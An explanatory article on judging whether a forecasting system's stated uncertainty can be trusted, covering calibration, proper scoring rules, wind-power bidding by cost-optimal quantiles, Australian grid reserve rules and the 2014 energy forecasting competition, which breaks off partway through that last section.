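# Can an AI system's stated uncertainty be trusted in high-stakes decisions?

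## What stated uncertainty is and how forecasts of it are scored

Many AI systems indicate how wrong their answers may be. A program that forecasts wind power gives a range around its figure, and a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will write "85% sure" if a user asks how confident it is. These ranges and percentages are called stated uncertainty, and people rely on them most when one kind of mistake is much worse than another. A grid operator wastes some money by holding too much power in reserve, but may have to cut customers off if the reserve is too small. Operators in Great Britain size the reserve to fall short in only about four hours a year, as de Vilmarest, Browell and colleagues (2023) note in *Adaptive Probabilistic Forecasting of Electricity (Net-)Load*. The reserve must therefore be sufficient 99.95% of the time, so operators depend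 on the extreme end of the forecast, where a small error in the stated uncertainty matters a great deal.

Whether a statement of uncertainty deserves trust is an empirical question. Meteorologists and energy forecasters have studied it for decades, and they have the advantage of usually learning the outcome within a day or two. Their methods apply to any system that expresses its uncertainty in numbers, including language models.

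### One answer in three forms

Suppose an operator asks a forecasting system how many megawatts (MW) a wind farm will produce at noon tomorrow, and the system's best estimate is 100. The system can state its uncertainty as a prediction interval, with a 90% probability that output will be between 83.6 and 116.4 MW. It can list quantiles, which are values that output should fall below with a given probability: 83.6 MW at 5%, 93.3 at 25%, 100 at 50%, 106.7 at 75% and 116.4 at 95%. Or it can give the probability of a yes/no event, such as an 84% chance that output will exceed 90 MW.

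All of these figures come from the same normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, but the system makes a different claim with each. With the interval, it claims that nine in ten such intervals should contain the outcome over a long run. That 90% is the interval's nominal level. Forecasters usually mean a central interval, which runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, so one outcome in twenty should fall below it and one in twenty above. With the list of quantiles, the system makes a separate claim at every level listed, which gives more detail about the shape of the risk. With the percentage, it claims only that about 84% of all the events it puts at 84% will happen, which doesn't indicate how far below 90 MW the output might drop. A language model's confidence in an answer is this kind of percentage, where the event is that the answer is right.

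No single case can settle any of these claims. If the farm produces 120 MW, the interval has missed, but even a perfect 90% interval misses one time in ten. Maciejowska, Uniejewski and Weron (2022) point out in *Forecasting Electricity Prices* that nobody ever observes the true distribution, only one draw from it. The evidence therefore has to come from a record of many forecasts and their outcomes.

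### Calibration, coverage and sharpness

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. *Verifying probabilistic forecasts* (Gneiting, Raftery and colleagues, 2004) defines a method as calibrated if events it gives probability p happen with relative frequency p. Energy forecasters call this reliability. The usual check for intervals is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. A system whose 90% intervals contain 75% of outcomes is overconfident because its intervals are too narrow.

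Coverage is a necessary but weak check. A system could give a range from zero to the wind farm's full capacity on nine days out of ten, and a range below zero on the tenth. Its coverage would be exactly 90%, but the operator would learn nothing from it. A more reasonable forecaster might issue the same range every day, using the one that held 90% of past outcomes. Meteorologists call this a climatological forecast. It is calibrated by construction, but it doesn't account for tomorrow's weather.

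It lacks sharpness, which is how narrow the stated intervals or distributions are, whatever the outcomes. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) uses a simulation to show how much coverage can miss. In each of 10,000 rounds, a computer drew a number to stand for the current state of the weather, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution centred on that number, with standard deviation 1. Four artificial forecasters stated distributions for the outcome. One, which the meteorologist Thomas Hamill had proposed, passes each forecast at random to one of three students, each of whom is wrong in some way.

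| Forecaster | What it does | Coverage of 90% intervals | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | Sees the state, gives the right distribution | 90.0% | 3.29 |
| Hamill's | Uses a student who aims too high, too low or too wide | 89.5% | 3.62 |
| Unfocused | Blends the right distribution with a shifted copy | 90.1% | 3.68 |
| Climatological | Ignores the state | 90.7% | 4.65 |

The four forecasters have practically the same coverage, which ranges from 50.1% to 51.3% for their 50% intervals. But the climatological forecaster's intervals are 41% wider than the ideal forecaster's, and Hamill's forecaster never issues a correct distribution.

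### Four scores

A scoring rule takes a forecast and its outcome and returns one number that combines calibration and sharpness. The standard treatment is *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005), a technical report better known in its 2007 journal version. It treats scores as rewards, so higher is better. Most later work treats them as penalties, as noted in *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025). Every score below is also a penalty, so lower is better.

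The pinball loss scores a single quantile. Let q be the value stated for level τ (so τ = 0.95 for the 95% quantile) and y the outcome:

pinball loss = τ × (y − q) if y ≥ q

pinball loss = (1 − τ) × (q − y) if y < q

At the 95% level, an outcome 10 MW above the stated quantile costs 9.5, and an outcome 10 MW below it costs 0.5. (A trader whose own losses are lopsided can choose which quantile to act on by the same arithmetic.)

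For an interval with ends l and u and nominal level 1 − α, where α is 0.1 for a 90% interval, the interval score is the width plus a penalty for each miss:

interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the nearer end, if y lies outside)

Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score back at least to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and energy forecasters often call it the Winkler score. For a 90% interval, the penalty multiplier 2/α is 20. The wind farm's interval is 32.9 MW wide, so any outcome inside it scores 32.9. An outcome 5 MW above the upper end scores 32.9 + 20 × 5, or about 133.

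The penalty rate of 2/α follows from the pinball loss. The interval score is 2/α times the sum of two pinball losses, one for l as a quantile at level α/2 and one for u as a quantile at level 1 − α/2. When y lies inside the interval, the two losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which sum to (α/2)(u − l). When y lies below l, they are (1 − α/2)(l − y) and (α/2)(u − y), which sum to (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y). By symmetry, when y lies above u, the sum is (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). *Isotonic Quantile Regression Averaging for uncertainty quantification of electricity price forecasts* (Lipiecki and Uniejewski, 2025) instead averages the two pinball losses, which gives the interval score times α/4.

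To see how the score behaves in the wind farm example, suppose the outcome actually follows the normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10, and four systems each give a "90%" interval.

| Stated interval | True coverage | Width | Expected penalty for misses | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 83.6 to 116.4 (correct) | 90% | 32.9 | 8.4 | 41 |
| 91.8 to 108.2 (half the width) | 59% | 16.4 | 46.2 | 63 |
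| 67.1 to 132.9 (double the width) | 99.9% | 65.8 | 0.1 | 66 |
| 76.7 to 113.4 (lopsided) | 90% | 36.7 | 9.0 | 46 |

Halving the interval's width worsens the score about as much as doubling it. The overconfident system is penalized mainly for missed outcomes and the underconfident one for width. The interval in the last row has perfect coverage, but 9% of outcomes lie above it and 1% below. It would pass a coverage check, although an operator worried about high output would face nearly twice the risk implied by the interval.

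Lopsided intervals of this kind occur in practice. Lipiecki and Uniejewski tested seven ways of putting ranges around forecasts of German electricity prices from 2020 to 2024. They measured tail bias, the share of outcomes above the interval minus the share below. Conformal prediction, a simple method that sets the width of an interval from past errors, had good coverage at the 98% level, but its misses fell much more often on one side than the other. Its score at that level was 27% worse than the best method's.

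When a system states a whole distribution, the usual choice is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS. Write F(x) for the stated probability that the outcome is at most x:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

The term 1{y ≤ x} is 1 when the outcome is at most x and 0 otherwise, so the integral measures the gap between the stated curve and a perfect forecast that jumps from 0 to 1 at the outcome. The CRPS also equals twice the pinball loss averaged over all quantile levels, which makes it the natural extension of the two scores above. A third form is handy for systems that produce samples:

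CRPS = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

Here X and X′ are two independent draws from the stated distribution, and E is the average over such draws. The score has the same units as the outcome and equals the absolute error for a single figure with no stated uncertainty, so forecasts with and without stated uncertainty can be compared directly. For the wind farm, the expected CRPS is 5.6 MW for the correct distribution and 8.0 MW for the single figure of 100. In the simulation by Gneiting and colleagues, the forecasters could not be told apart by coverage, but their CRPS values differed. The CRPS was 0.56 for the ideal forecaster, 0.61 for Hamill's, 0.63 for the unfocused one and 0.78 for the climatological one.

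Percentages call for the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

Brier score = (p − o)²

An 84% forecast has a Brier score of 0.03 if the event happens and 0.71 if it does not. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores for forecasts at every possible threshold, such as whether output will exceed 90 MW or 91 MW.

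These scores are hard to interpret on their own. A score of 41 may be excellent for a gusty site and poor for a calm one, and Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores can be compared directly only if they come from exactly the same set of cases. The common remedy is a skill score, which is 1 minus the ratio of the system's average score to that of a simple reference, such as the climatological forecast. A perfect forecast gets 1, and anything below 0 is worse than the reference.

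### Why honest statements score best

All four scores are proper. That means a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probabilities it actually holds. The Brier score makes this easy to check. If an event has probability r and the forecaster states p, the expected score is

r(1 − p)² + (1 − r)p² = (p − r)² + r(1 − r)

The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest when p equals r. A forecaster who thinks an event is 70% likely expects a Brier score of 0.21 if they state 70% and 0.30 if they state 100%. If the score were instead the absolute difference between p and o, the same forecaster would expect 0.42 for stating 70% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Tuning a system to that score would exaggerate its confidence, even though the score looks as reasonable as the Brier score.

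Raising the upper end of a 90% interval by one unit always adds 1 to the width term of the interval score, and it reduces the penalty by 20 if the outcome lies above the new upper end. The change improves the expected score as long as the chance of such an outcome exceeds 1 in 20. The best upper end is therefore the 95% quantile and, by the same reasoning, the best lower end is the 5% quantile.

Gneiting and Raftery give a real example of improper scores rewarding overconfidence. A weather centre at the University of Washington ran five versions of its model for the Pacific Northwest and used the spread among them as a measure of uncertainty. Over 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the first half of 2000, the typical spread was 2.13 millibars and the typical error was 3.30, so the raw spread was overconfident and needed widening. Under four proper scores, the best multiplier for the spread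 was between 1.62 and 2.41. They also tried two improper scores: the linear score, which simply rewards a high stated density at the value that occurred, and a close relative of it. The best multipliers under these were 0.05 and 0.02, which would shrink an already overconfident forecast almost to a single point.

A proper score is not necessarily suitable for every decision, and the common scores are weakest for high-stakes ones. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and a system puts it at 0.1%. That tenfold error could be decisive for a grid operator or a hospital, but it adds only 0.00008 to the expected Brier score. Gneiting and Raftery explain this in terms of yes/no decisions. The Brier score gives equal weight to every ratio between the loss from a false alarm and the loss from a missed event, so cases where the two losses are very unequal contribute little to the total. The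 logarithmic score, which is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also proper and gives the extremes far more weight. Its penalty is infinite when an event happens that a system had put at zero.

The CRPS has the same weakness in its tails. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey (2026) forecast French electricity demand in *Combining Weather Forecast Aggregation and State-Space Models for Adaptive Probabilistic Electricity Load Forecasting*. A better model of the uncertainty lowered the CRPS from 285 to 281 MW, a reported gain of 1.2%, but it lowered the pinball loss at the 1% and 99% quantiles by 14% and 11%. The improvement would have looked minor to someone who saw only the CRPS. For a person who acts on the 99% quantile, the pinball loss at that quantile is the more useful score.

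### Reliability diagrams and the energy forecasters' rule

A score ranks systems but does not show what is wrong with their forecasts, so forecasters also draw a reliability diagram. The horizontal axis shows the stated level of each quantile, and the vertical axis shows the share of outcomes that fell below it. A calibrated system's curve follows the diagonal. An overconfident system's curve lies above the diagonal at low levels and below it at high levels, because too many outcomes fall below its low quantiles and above its high ones. If the forecasts are simply too high, the whole curve lies above the diagonal. For confidence stated as a percentage, forecasters group the answers by confidence and plot the share of each group that was right. Expected calibration error, a common measure for language models, averages the gaps between stated confidence and that share.

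A system's intervals can have the right coverage at one level and the wrong coverage at another, so it helps to check every level together. Gneiting and colleagues compared three methods of forecasting wind speed two hours ahead at the Stateline wind farm, on the border of Oregon and Washington, using 5,136 forecasts from 2003. One standard statistical method's 90% intervals contained the actual wind speed 90.4% of the time, but its 50% intervals contained it 55.6% of the time, so they were wider than necessary.

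Another way to display calibration is to record where each outcome fell within its stated distribution, as a number between 0 and 1, and plot these numbers in a histogram. A calibrated system produces a flat histogram. Typically, distributions that are too narrow produce a U shape, ones that are too wide produce a hump, and biased ones produce a slope.

These tools underlie the rule that Gneiting and colleagues proposed and energy forecasters adopted, which is to maximise sharpness subject to calibration. An evaluator first checks that the stated probabilities match observed outcomes, then prefers the system with the narrowest distributions among those that pass. De Vilmarest, Dumas and Thorey follow this order in their work on French energy demand. The order makes sense for anyone acting on the forecasts, because a narrow interval that fails the first check encourages decisions that the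 evidence does not support.

The rule is only as reliable as the calibration check that comes first. Gneiting and Raftery compared three kinds of 95% interval on an artificial series whose next value is sometimes easy and sometimes hard to predict. Over 100,000 forecasts each, all three had coverage within 0.1 percentage points of 95%. Their average widths were 4.00 for the correct interval, 5.45 for one that never changed, and 3.79 for one made as narrow as possible while keeping its overall coverage. A naive reading of the rule would favor the narrowest, even though it shrinks to a single point exactly when the next value is hardest to predict. Its interval score is worse than the correct interval's, 10.64 against 9.55, where lower is better. Gneiting and colleagues conjecture that the rule leads to the ideal forecast only if calibration holds within subsets of the record as well as overall.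 They also construct cases in which a forecaster who meets weaker forms of calibration looks sharper than the ideal one.

### How many outcomes a check needs

Observed coverage is an estimate of a system's true coverage. If true coverage is c and there are n independent outcomes, the standard error is √(c(1 − c)/n), and observed coverage will fall within about two standard errors of c 95% of the time. For a true coverage of 90%, that range is about 2 percentage points either way with 1,000 outcomes and 6 points with 100. Observed coverage of 85% over 100 outcomes would therefore not be strong evidence that true coverage is below 90%.

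High levels need much longer records because misses are rare. A system with no misses in 300 independent cases probably has a true miss rate below 1%, because a system with a rate of exactly 1% would have a record that clean only 5% of the time. The record does not show that the miss rate is as low as one in a thousand. As a rough rule, zero misses in n cases puts an upper limit of 3/n on the miss rate. The British reserve can tolerate a shortfall in 0.05% of hours, so meeting that limit would take 6,000 independent hours without a miss, and a system with exactly the right miss rate would manage that only one time in twenty. A few months of data therefore cannot directly verify a 99.95% level.

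The 8,760 hours in a year provide less evidence than 8,760 independent outcomes would. One badly forecast storm can push a whole day's outcomes outside their intervals, and those 24 misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to 24. Suppose 1,000 outcomes come in 50 groups of 20. If each group hits or misses as a block, the record is equivalent to 50 independent outcomes, and the margin of error on 90% coverage grows from 2 percentage points to 8. With partial dependence, the effective number is n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the number of outcomes, m is the group size and ρ is the correlation between hits in the same group. At a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 outcomes are equivalent to about 150 independent ones. A language model's hits and misses on 20 questions about the same country or disease may also share a cause.

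Statistical tests only partly address this. Maciejowska and colleagues describe the two that energy forecasters use most. Kupiec's test checks whether the share of hits matches the nominal level, and it treats the hits as independent. Christoffersen's tests also check whether misses cluster, so they can detect a system that does well for months and then fails for a week. Gneiting and colleagues warn that formal tests are often hard to apply when outcomes depend on each other in more complicated ways, for instance across neighbouring places.

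Conditions can change while a long record of forecasts accumulates, so good calibration at the start doesn't guarantee that a model's intervals will stay reliable. De Vilmarest and colleagues tracked forecasts of electricity demand, net of local wind and solar generation, in 14 British regions from 2019 to 2021, a period that included the pandemic. For a model fitted on data through 2018 and never updated, the CRPS (scaled to be comparable across regions) worsened from 0.231 in 2019 to 0.454 in 2021. For a version that kept updating, it went from 0.202 to 0.209 over the same period.

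Averages can also hide errors that exist all along. The 90% intervals of Hamill's forecaster cover 89.5% of outcomes overall, but that figure combines the results of three students. Coverage is about 86% for the student who aims too high and for the one who aims too low, and about 97% for the third. The first student's misses fall mostly below the interval and the second's mostly above, so the two biases cancel in the pooled record. An operator who always happened to get the first student would find the outcome below the interval about 13% of the time, instead of the stated 5%. An AI system's average could likewise hide errors that differ between easy and hard questions, or between common and rare diseases.

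The obvious safeguard is to check calibration separately in each group that matters to the decision, but this takes a lot of data. Splitting 1,000 outcomes into ten equal groups leaves 100 in each, with a 95% margin of error of 6 points per group. Even if the system is perfectly calibrated in all ten, there is a 40% chance that at least one will fall outside its margin by luck. A group that looks miscalibrated therefore needs to be checked against new outcomes before anyone corrects for it.

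## A wind farm's bids in the Dutch electricity market

In markets such as the Dutch and Danish ones, a wind power producer uses a forecast to sell each hour's electricity a day ahead. If the farm generates more than the producer sold, the surplus usually earns less than the day-ahead price. If it generates less, the producer must buy the missing energy, usually for more than that price. One of these losses is often much larger than the other, so the most profitable bid may be well above or below the best estimate of output. The producer needs the forecast's stated uncertainty to calculate how far above or below to bid.

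### The bid with the lowest expected cost

Suppose the day-ahead price is €30 per megawatt-hour (MWh), and a producer earns €3 for each surplus MWh and pays €40 for each missing one. If it sells 10 MWh and generates 12, it receives €306. With a perfect forecast it would have sold all 12 for €360, so it loses €27 on each surplus MWh. It loses €10 on each missing MWh, because it sells the energy for €30 and then has to buy it for €40.

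Zugno, Jónsson and Pinson (2013), in *Trading wind energy on the basis of probabilistic forecasts*, derive the best bid from these two costs. Let b be the energy sold, W the actual output, s the cost of each surplus MWh and h the cost of each missing one. Then

revenue = day-ahead price × W − imbalance cost

imbalance cost = s × (W − b) if W ≥ b

imbalance cost = h × (b − W) if W < b

The first term of the revenue is what a producer with a perfect forecast would earn, and the bid does not affect it. The producer therefore maximizes expected revenue by minimizing the expected imbalance cost.

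Now suppose the producer raises its bid by one small unit. If output ends up above the bid, the producer saves s, because it has one unit less of surplus. If output ends up below the bid, it pays h for one more missing unit. Write F(b) for the probability that output falls below b. The expected gain from the extra unit is

s × (1 − F(b)) − h × F(b)

The gain is positive for low bids and shrinks as the bid rises. The best bid is where it reaches zero, which is where

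F(b) = s / (s + h)

This is the cost-optimal quantile. A surplus costs €27 per MWh and a shortage €10, so the quantile's level is 27/37, or 73%. If a farm's output is normally distributed with a mean of 100 MWh and a standard deviation of 10 MWh, the best bid is 106.1 MWh. That bid leaves the producer short in 73% of hours, but its expected cost is €122 an hour, compared with €148 for a bid of 100 MWh.

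*Wind Energy* (2013) credits Bremnes with the first such solution for wind power, in 2004. The underlying problem is much older and is named the newsvendor problem, after a seller who must decide how many papers to stock before knowing how many people will want one. *Value-oriented forecast reconciliation for renewables in electricity markets* (2025) still starts from the same rule. In its general form, the rule sets the level at the unit cost of choosing too low a figure, divided by the sum of the unit costs of choosing too low and too high a figure.

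The pinball loss, the score for a single quantile, has the same lopsided shape as the imbalance cost. If the bid is the stated quantile and the level is s/(s + h), multiplying the loss by s + h gives s(W − b) for a surplus and h(b − W) for a shortage. So

imbalance cost = (s + h) × pinball loss at level s/(s + h)

A producer choosing between two forecasting systems can thus use their scores to calculate how much money one would save over the other. In the example, a system whose average pinball loss at the 73% level is 1 MWh lower saves €37 an hour. When the penalties change from hour to hour, the relevant level does too.

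### A simulated year of trading

Pinson, Chevallier and Kariniotakis (2007), in *Trading Wind Generation From Short-Term Probabilistic Forecasts of Wind Power*, measured how much the rule could be worth. They simulated a year of bids by a 15 MW wind farm in Ireland at Dutch prices from 2002, using four strategies. In the crudest, called persistence, the producer assumes that output will stay at its latest measured level. In the second, it sells the single best estimate from an advanced forecasting method. In the other two, it sells a quantile whose level is based on average penalties, taken over the whole year in one strategy and over each quarter in the other.

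| Bid | Revenue as a share of the perfect-forecast maximum | Share lost to imbalances |
|---|---|---|
| Persistence | 79.1% | 20.9% |
| Advanced point forecast | 87.0% | 13.0% |
| Quantile, yearly average penalties | 89.1% | 10.9% |
| Quantile, quarterly average penalties | 92.1% | 7.9% |

Switching from persistence to the advanced forecast gained 7.9 percentage points of revenue. Using that forecast's uncertainty ranges gained up to 5.1 more, about two thirds of the gain from switching.

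The best quantile strategy increased the producer's imbalances from 40.6% of the energy produced to 55.5%, but reduced their total cost by 39%. The errors were more often in the cheaper direction, and the average cost per MWh of imbalance fell by more than half. Someone who judged the bids by their accuracy would have picked the less profitable strategy.

These gains are probably higher than a real trader could have expected, because the simulation assumed that the producer knew the average penalties in advance, although the wind forecasts did not use hindsight. Three of the 5.1 points came from replacing yearly averages with quarterly ones, which assumes more detailed knowledge of future penalties.

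Zugno and colleagues removed this advantage in a later test, which covered ten months of 2008 in eastern Denmark. They used forecasts of prices and penalties as well as wind. In that market a producer paid a penalty only if its error added to the imbalance of the whole system, so in any hour at least one of the two costs was zero. They proved that the producer can calculate the level from expected costs. If there is a 60% chance that a surplus will cost €20 per MWh and a 30% chance that a shortage will cost the same, the expected costs are €12 and €6, and the level is 12/(12 + 6), or 67%.

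The strategy still cut imbalance costs significantly, but it exposed the producer to occasional severe losses. If the price forecast gives a very high probability that only surpluses will be penalized, the rule has the producer bid close to the farm's full capacity. When that forecast is wrong, the producer has to buy a large amount of energy at a bad price. Zugno and colleagues therefore limited how far the bid could move from the point forecast, in one version by an amount of energy and in another by a range of probability levels. Both limits protect against overconfidence about the market, which can be as damaging as overconfidence about the wind.

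### When the rule stops working

The derivation assumes that penalties are independent of the producer's own error, which is doubtful for a wind farm. If the wind across a region is stronger than forecast, most farms there have a surplus at once. The system then has too much power, and the penalty for a surplus rises just when this producer has one. Zugno and colleagues acknowledge that weather can affect both output and penalties in a small power system, and leave this to future work. The Dutch simulation largely avoided the problem because Irish wind has little influence on Dutch imbalances, but a farm in the Netherlands might not have done as well.

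The producer must also be too small to move prices. *Risk Averse Bidding of Wind Power* (Jónsson, Ryan and colleagues, 2012) explains that when a large producer deliberately sells more than it expects to generate, it makes a system-wide shortage more likely and so raises its chance of paying the penalty it hoped to avoid. Many small producers can have the same effect if they all follow the rule, because their output rises and falls together.

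The rule fails for a different reason in markets that settle surpluses and shortages at a single price. Revenue there is linear in the bid, so a producer that cares only about average revenue should sell either nothing or its full capacity, depending on which way it expects the price to move. Few producers would accept that risk. *Risk Constrained Trading Strategies for Stochastic Generation with a Single-Price Balancing Market* (2017) offers a more cautious use of quantiles. The producer chooses which direction of imbalance it wants and with what probability, then sells the quantile that gives that probability.

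### The cost of acting on the wrong spread

Everything so far also assumes that the stated distribution is correct. *Online Decision Making for Trading Wind Energy* (2022) notes that in practice neither the true distribution nor the best level is generally known. To get an idea of what a mistake costs, suppose a buyer has to order stock for a demand that follows a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Each unit short costs 90 and each unit left over costs 10. Because a missing unit costs nine times as much as a leftover one, the buyer should order the 90% quantile and accept a 10% risk of running short.

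| What the buyer acts on | Order | Actual risk of shortage | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True standard deviation, 10 | 112.8 | 10% | 175 |
| Half the true value, 5 | 106.4 | 26% | 222 |
| Double the true value, 20 | 125.6 | 0.5% | 258 |
| The mean alone | 100 | 50% | 399 |

With the halved spread, the buyer believes the risk of shortage is 10% when it is 26%, and pays about a quarter more than necessary. A spread that is wrong by a factor of two in either direction is still far better than none. A buyer who distrusts the system's ranges and uses only its best estimate has the highest cost in the table.

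The buyer can respond better if it has a record of past forecasts. After a few hundred independent orders, it would notice that demand exceeded the stated 90% quantile about 26% of the time. It could then find the stated quantile that demand exceeded one time in ten. For a system that halves the spread, this is the stated 99.5% quantile, and ordering that amount brings the cost back to 175. The correction works as long as the system keeps making the same error.

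At the prices in this example, overconfidence costs less than equally large underconfidence. The more expensive a shortage becomes relative to a leftover, the more overconfidence costs relative to underconfidence.

### Bidding against the worst case

Bidding the cost-optimal quantile gives the lowest average cost, but a producer may also care about the worst case. Pinson and colleagues compare it with a minimax strategy for risk-averse producers, who choose the bid whose worst possible outcome costs least. For a 15 MW farm bidding b MW with the costs used above, the worst surplus occurs at full output and costs 27 × (15 − b), while the worst shortage occurs at zero output and costs 10 × b. The larger of these costs is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at a bid of 10.9 MW and limits the cost in any hour to about €109.

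This guarantee doesn't depend on probabilities, so no error in the stated uncertainty can undermine it. But it is expensive, because the producer would offer 10.9 MW every hour, even with a forecast of almost no wind, and would pay close to the maximum through every calm spell. The producer could narrow the range by taking the lowest and highest plausible outputs from the forecast, but the bid would then depend on the extreme ends of the stated distribution, which are the hardest part to check.

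Jónsson and colleagues propose a middle way based on conditional value-at-risk, the average cost in the worst few per cent of cases. Their producer minimises a weighted mix of this and the expected cost. If the buyer in the table puts all the weight on the worst 5% of cases, the order rises from 112.8 to 121.5. The average cost in the worst 5% falls from 710 to 450, but the expected cost rises from 175 to 221. The cautious order also depends more on the tails of the demand distribution. It is calculated from the 4.5% and 99.5% quantiles, whereas the order with the lowest expected cost requires only the 90% quantile.

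A producer can also plan for errors in the forecast itself. *Distributionally robust trading strategies for renewable energy producers* (2022) proposes considering a set of distributions around the forecast distribution and choosing the bid with the best expected result under the least favourable of them. The set can cover uncertainty about the wind or about whether a surplus or a shortfall will be penalised. The producer still has to choose the set's size, and the natural guide is a record of how well calibrated past forecasts were.

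How cautious to be depends largely on whether losses average out. A wind power producer makes 8,760 hourly decisions a year. Jónsson and colleagues report the argument that it can ignore the risk in any one hour because only its quarterly or annual revenue matters. They are not fully persuaded, since a small error multiplied by a very large penalty can still be costly, and no equally large gain will offset it. The argument is weaker still for someone who may face the bad outcome only once.

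### Grid reserves and extreme quantiles

A grid operator's costs are far more unequal. Suppose each megawatt of shortage in a blackout costs a thousand times as much as a megawatt of reserve. The operator pays for reserve even when it goes unused, so another megawatt is worth buying whenever the chance of needing it exceeds one in a thousand. The best reserve is therefore the 99.9% quantile of the possible shortfall.

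At this level, overconfidence is much worse than underconfidence. Suppose the shortfall is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 100 MW. The operator then needs 309 MW of reserve. If each megawatt of reserve costs 1, the total expected cost, including shortages, is 337. An operator that believes the standard deviation is 200 MW buys 618 MW of reserve and pays 618. An operator that believes it is 50 MW buys only 155 MW, which raises the risk of a shortage from 0.1% to 6% and the expected cost to about 2,800.

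The shape of the tail now matters as well as the spread. Suppose the true errors have the same standard deviation but follow a Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, a bell curve with more extreme values. The 309 MW reserve then falls short 0.6% of the time, six times as often as planned, and the operator needs 507 MW. A check at the 95% level wouldn't reveal the problem, because errors would exceed the stated 95% quantile only 4% of the time, making the system look slightly too cautious.

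Few records are long enough to test the 99.9% quantile directly, which would take about 3,000 independent outcomes without a miss. If each day counts as one outcome, that is more than eight years, and the grid and the forecasting system will both have changed by then. The cost ratio is also uncertain because a blackout has no market price. The Australian Energy Market Commission, which makes the country's electricity market rules, describes its reliability standard as a trade-off between the cost of reliability and what customers are willing to pay for it (AEMC, 2025).

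The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) has a published rule that does not rely on such an extreme quantile. AEMC's *Declaration of Lack of Reserve Conditions* says AEMO must warn the market when the probability of having to cut customers off is "more than remote". AEMO's *Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) turn this into a number of megawatts called the Forecast Uncertainty Measure. AEMO forecasts the spare supply in each region and uses past errors to estimate how much too high the forecast might be. The measure is the 95% quantile of that error. If the measure is 600 MW and the forecast shows only 550 MW to spare, there is more than a 5% chance that the region will have no spare supply.

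The model behind the measure uses quantile regression, which fits a chosen quantile by minimising its pinball loss on past data. Its inputs include forecasts of temperature, sunshine, and wind and solar output, as well as the current error in the demand forecast and the time of day and year. AEMO retrains it every quarter, typically on five years of data. The same 95% level applies from half an hour to 72 hours ahead.

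AEMO combines the quantile, which it can check against outcomes, with a fixed margin for a specific bad event. It declares the second of its three warning levels when forecast reserves fall below the measure or the largest single loss of supply that it considers credible, such as the failure of a big generator, whichever is greater. The fixed margin resembles minimax, and it still protects customers when the stated uncertainty is too small.

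Estimating even a 95% quantile is difficult when it has to reflect the day's conditions. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2018) reports that an earlier model produced "spiky" values when few past cases resembled the current ones. AEMO also found that the model's highest temperature band was too broad to isolate extreme heat, and reset the outer bands to capture the hottest and coldest 1.5% of forecasts.

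WattClarity's *A case study into reserve uncertainty during peak demand events in the NEM*, by the market analyst Dan Lee, reconstructs 22 January 2024, when demand in Queensland passed the previous record by 8.6%. Thick cloud over Brisbane cut rooftop solar output at a rate of more than 1,500 MW an hour. At 14:26 AEMO forecast a second-level shortage for the evening, with a reserve requirement of 631 MW. It downgraded the warning at 16:00, just before solar output collapsed. Hour-ahead demand forecasts were up to 750 MW too low, an error beyond the 99th percentile for that summer. By 18:30 the region had 425 MW to spare.

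AEMO did not have to order any power cuts, although local network faults left more than 40,000 properties without power, which lowered demand and eased the strain. One bad day can't show that a 95% measure is miscalibrated. But AEMO needs the measure most on days of record heat, which have few precedents, and Lee notes that it isn't necessarily suited to sudden late changes such as a drop in rooftop solar.

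Market participants have mostly complained of too many warnings. AEMO's *Changes to Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2024) records that Shell Energy and two industry associations asked for a 50% level instead of 95%. They argued that false alarms can lead AEMO to pay for unneeded emergency reserves, and that a 50% level would treat forecasts that are too high and too low equally. Under the cost-optimal quantile rule, 50% is right only if a megawatt of missed shortage costs no more than a megawatt of unnecessary reserve, while 95% is right if it costs 19 times as much. AEMO kept 95% and deferred the question to a later review, without publishing a cost ratio to support either figure.

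The Justice and Equity Centre, a consumer group, took a more moderate position in its submission to that review, *ST PASA Replacement Project* (2026). It accepted that missed shortages and false alarms have unequal costs, but asked for settings as close as possible to "risk-neutral". An operator that is risk-neutral in the economic sense still minimises expected cost, so it would choose a high quantile wherever blackouts cost much more than reserves. According to AEMO's *Consultation on ST PASA Replacement Project Reserve Level Declaration Guidelines* (2026), the review ended in July 2026, and AEMO aims for the new guidelines to take effect on 31 March 2027.

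## The energy forecasting competitions of 2014 and 2024

For a trader in the Dutch market, a lower pinball loss at the right quantile level means a proportionally lower cost. Most comparisons of forecasting systems measure cost less directly, because they average the loss over many quantile levels and ignore what any particular user stands to lose. *On the quality and value of probabilistic forecasts of wind generation* distinguishes a forecast's quality (its statistical performance) from its value to the person who acts on it. Two large competitions provide evidence on whether higher-quality forecasts lead to better decisions.

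### Scoring quantiles in 2014

The Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014 drew 581 participants from 61 countries. Its four tracks covered electricity demand, electricity prices, wind power and solar power. Entrants had to state 99 quantiles, from 1% to 99%, for every hour. R-bloggers' *Global energy forecasting competitions* explains that the organizers wanted a score that took the whole distribution into account, so they averaged the pinball loss over all 99 levels and all hours.

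*A hybrid model of kernel density estimation and quantile regression* (Haben and Giasemidis, 2016) describes the demand track from an entrant's side. In each of 12 weekly rounds, teams forecast every hour of the following month. The organizers ranked them by their percentage improvement on a benchmark, with more weight on later rounds, and the winning team averaged 50.8%. The benchmark used the previous year's demand for all 99 quantiles, so its forecasts included no uncertainty, and teams could improve on it somewhat just by giving a sensible range.

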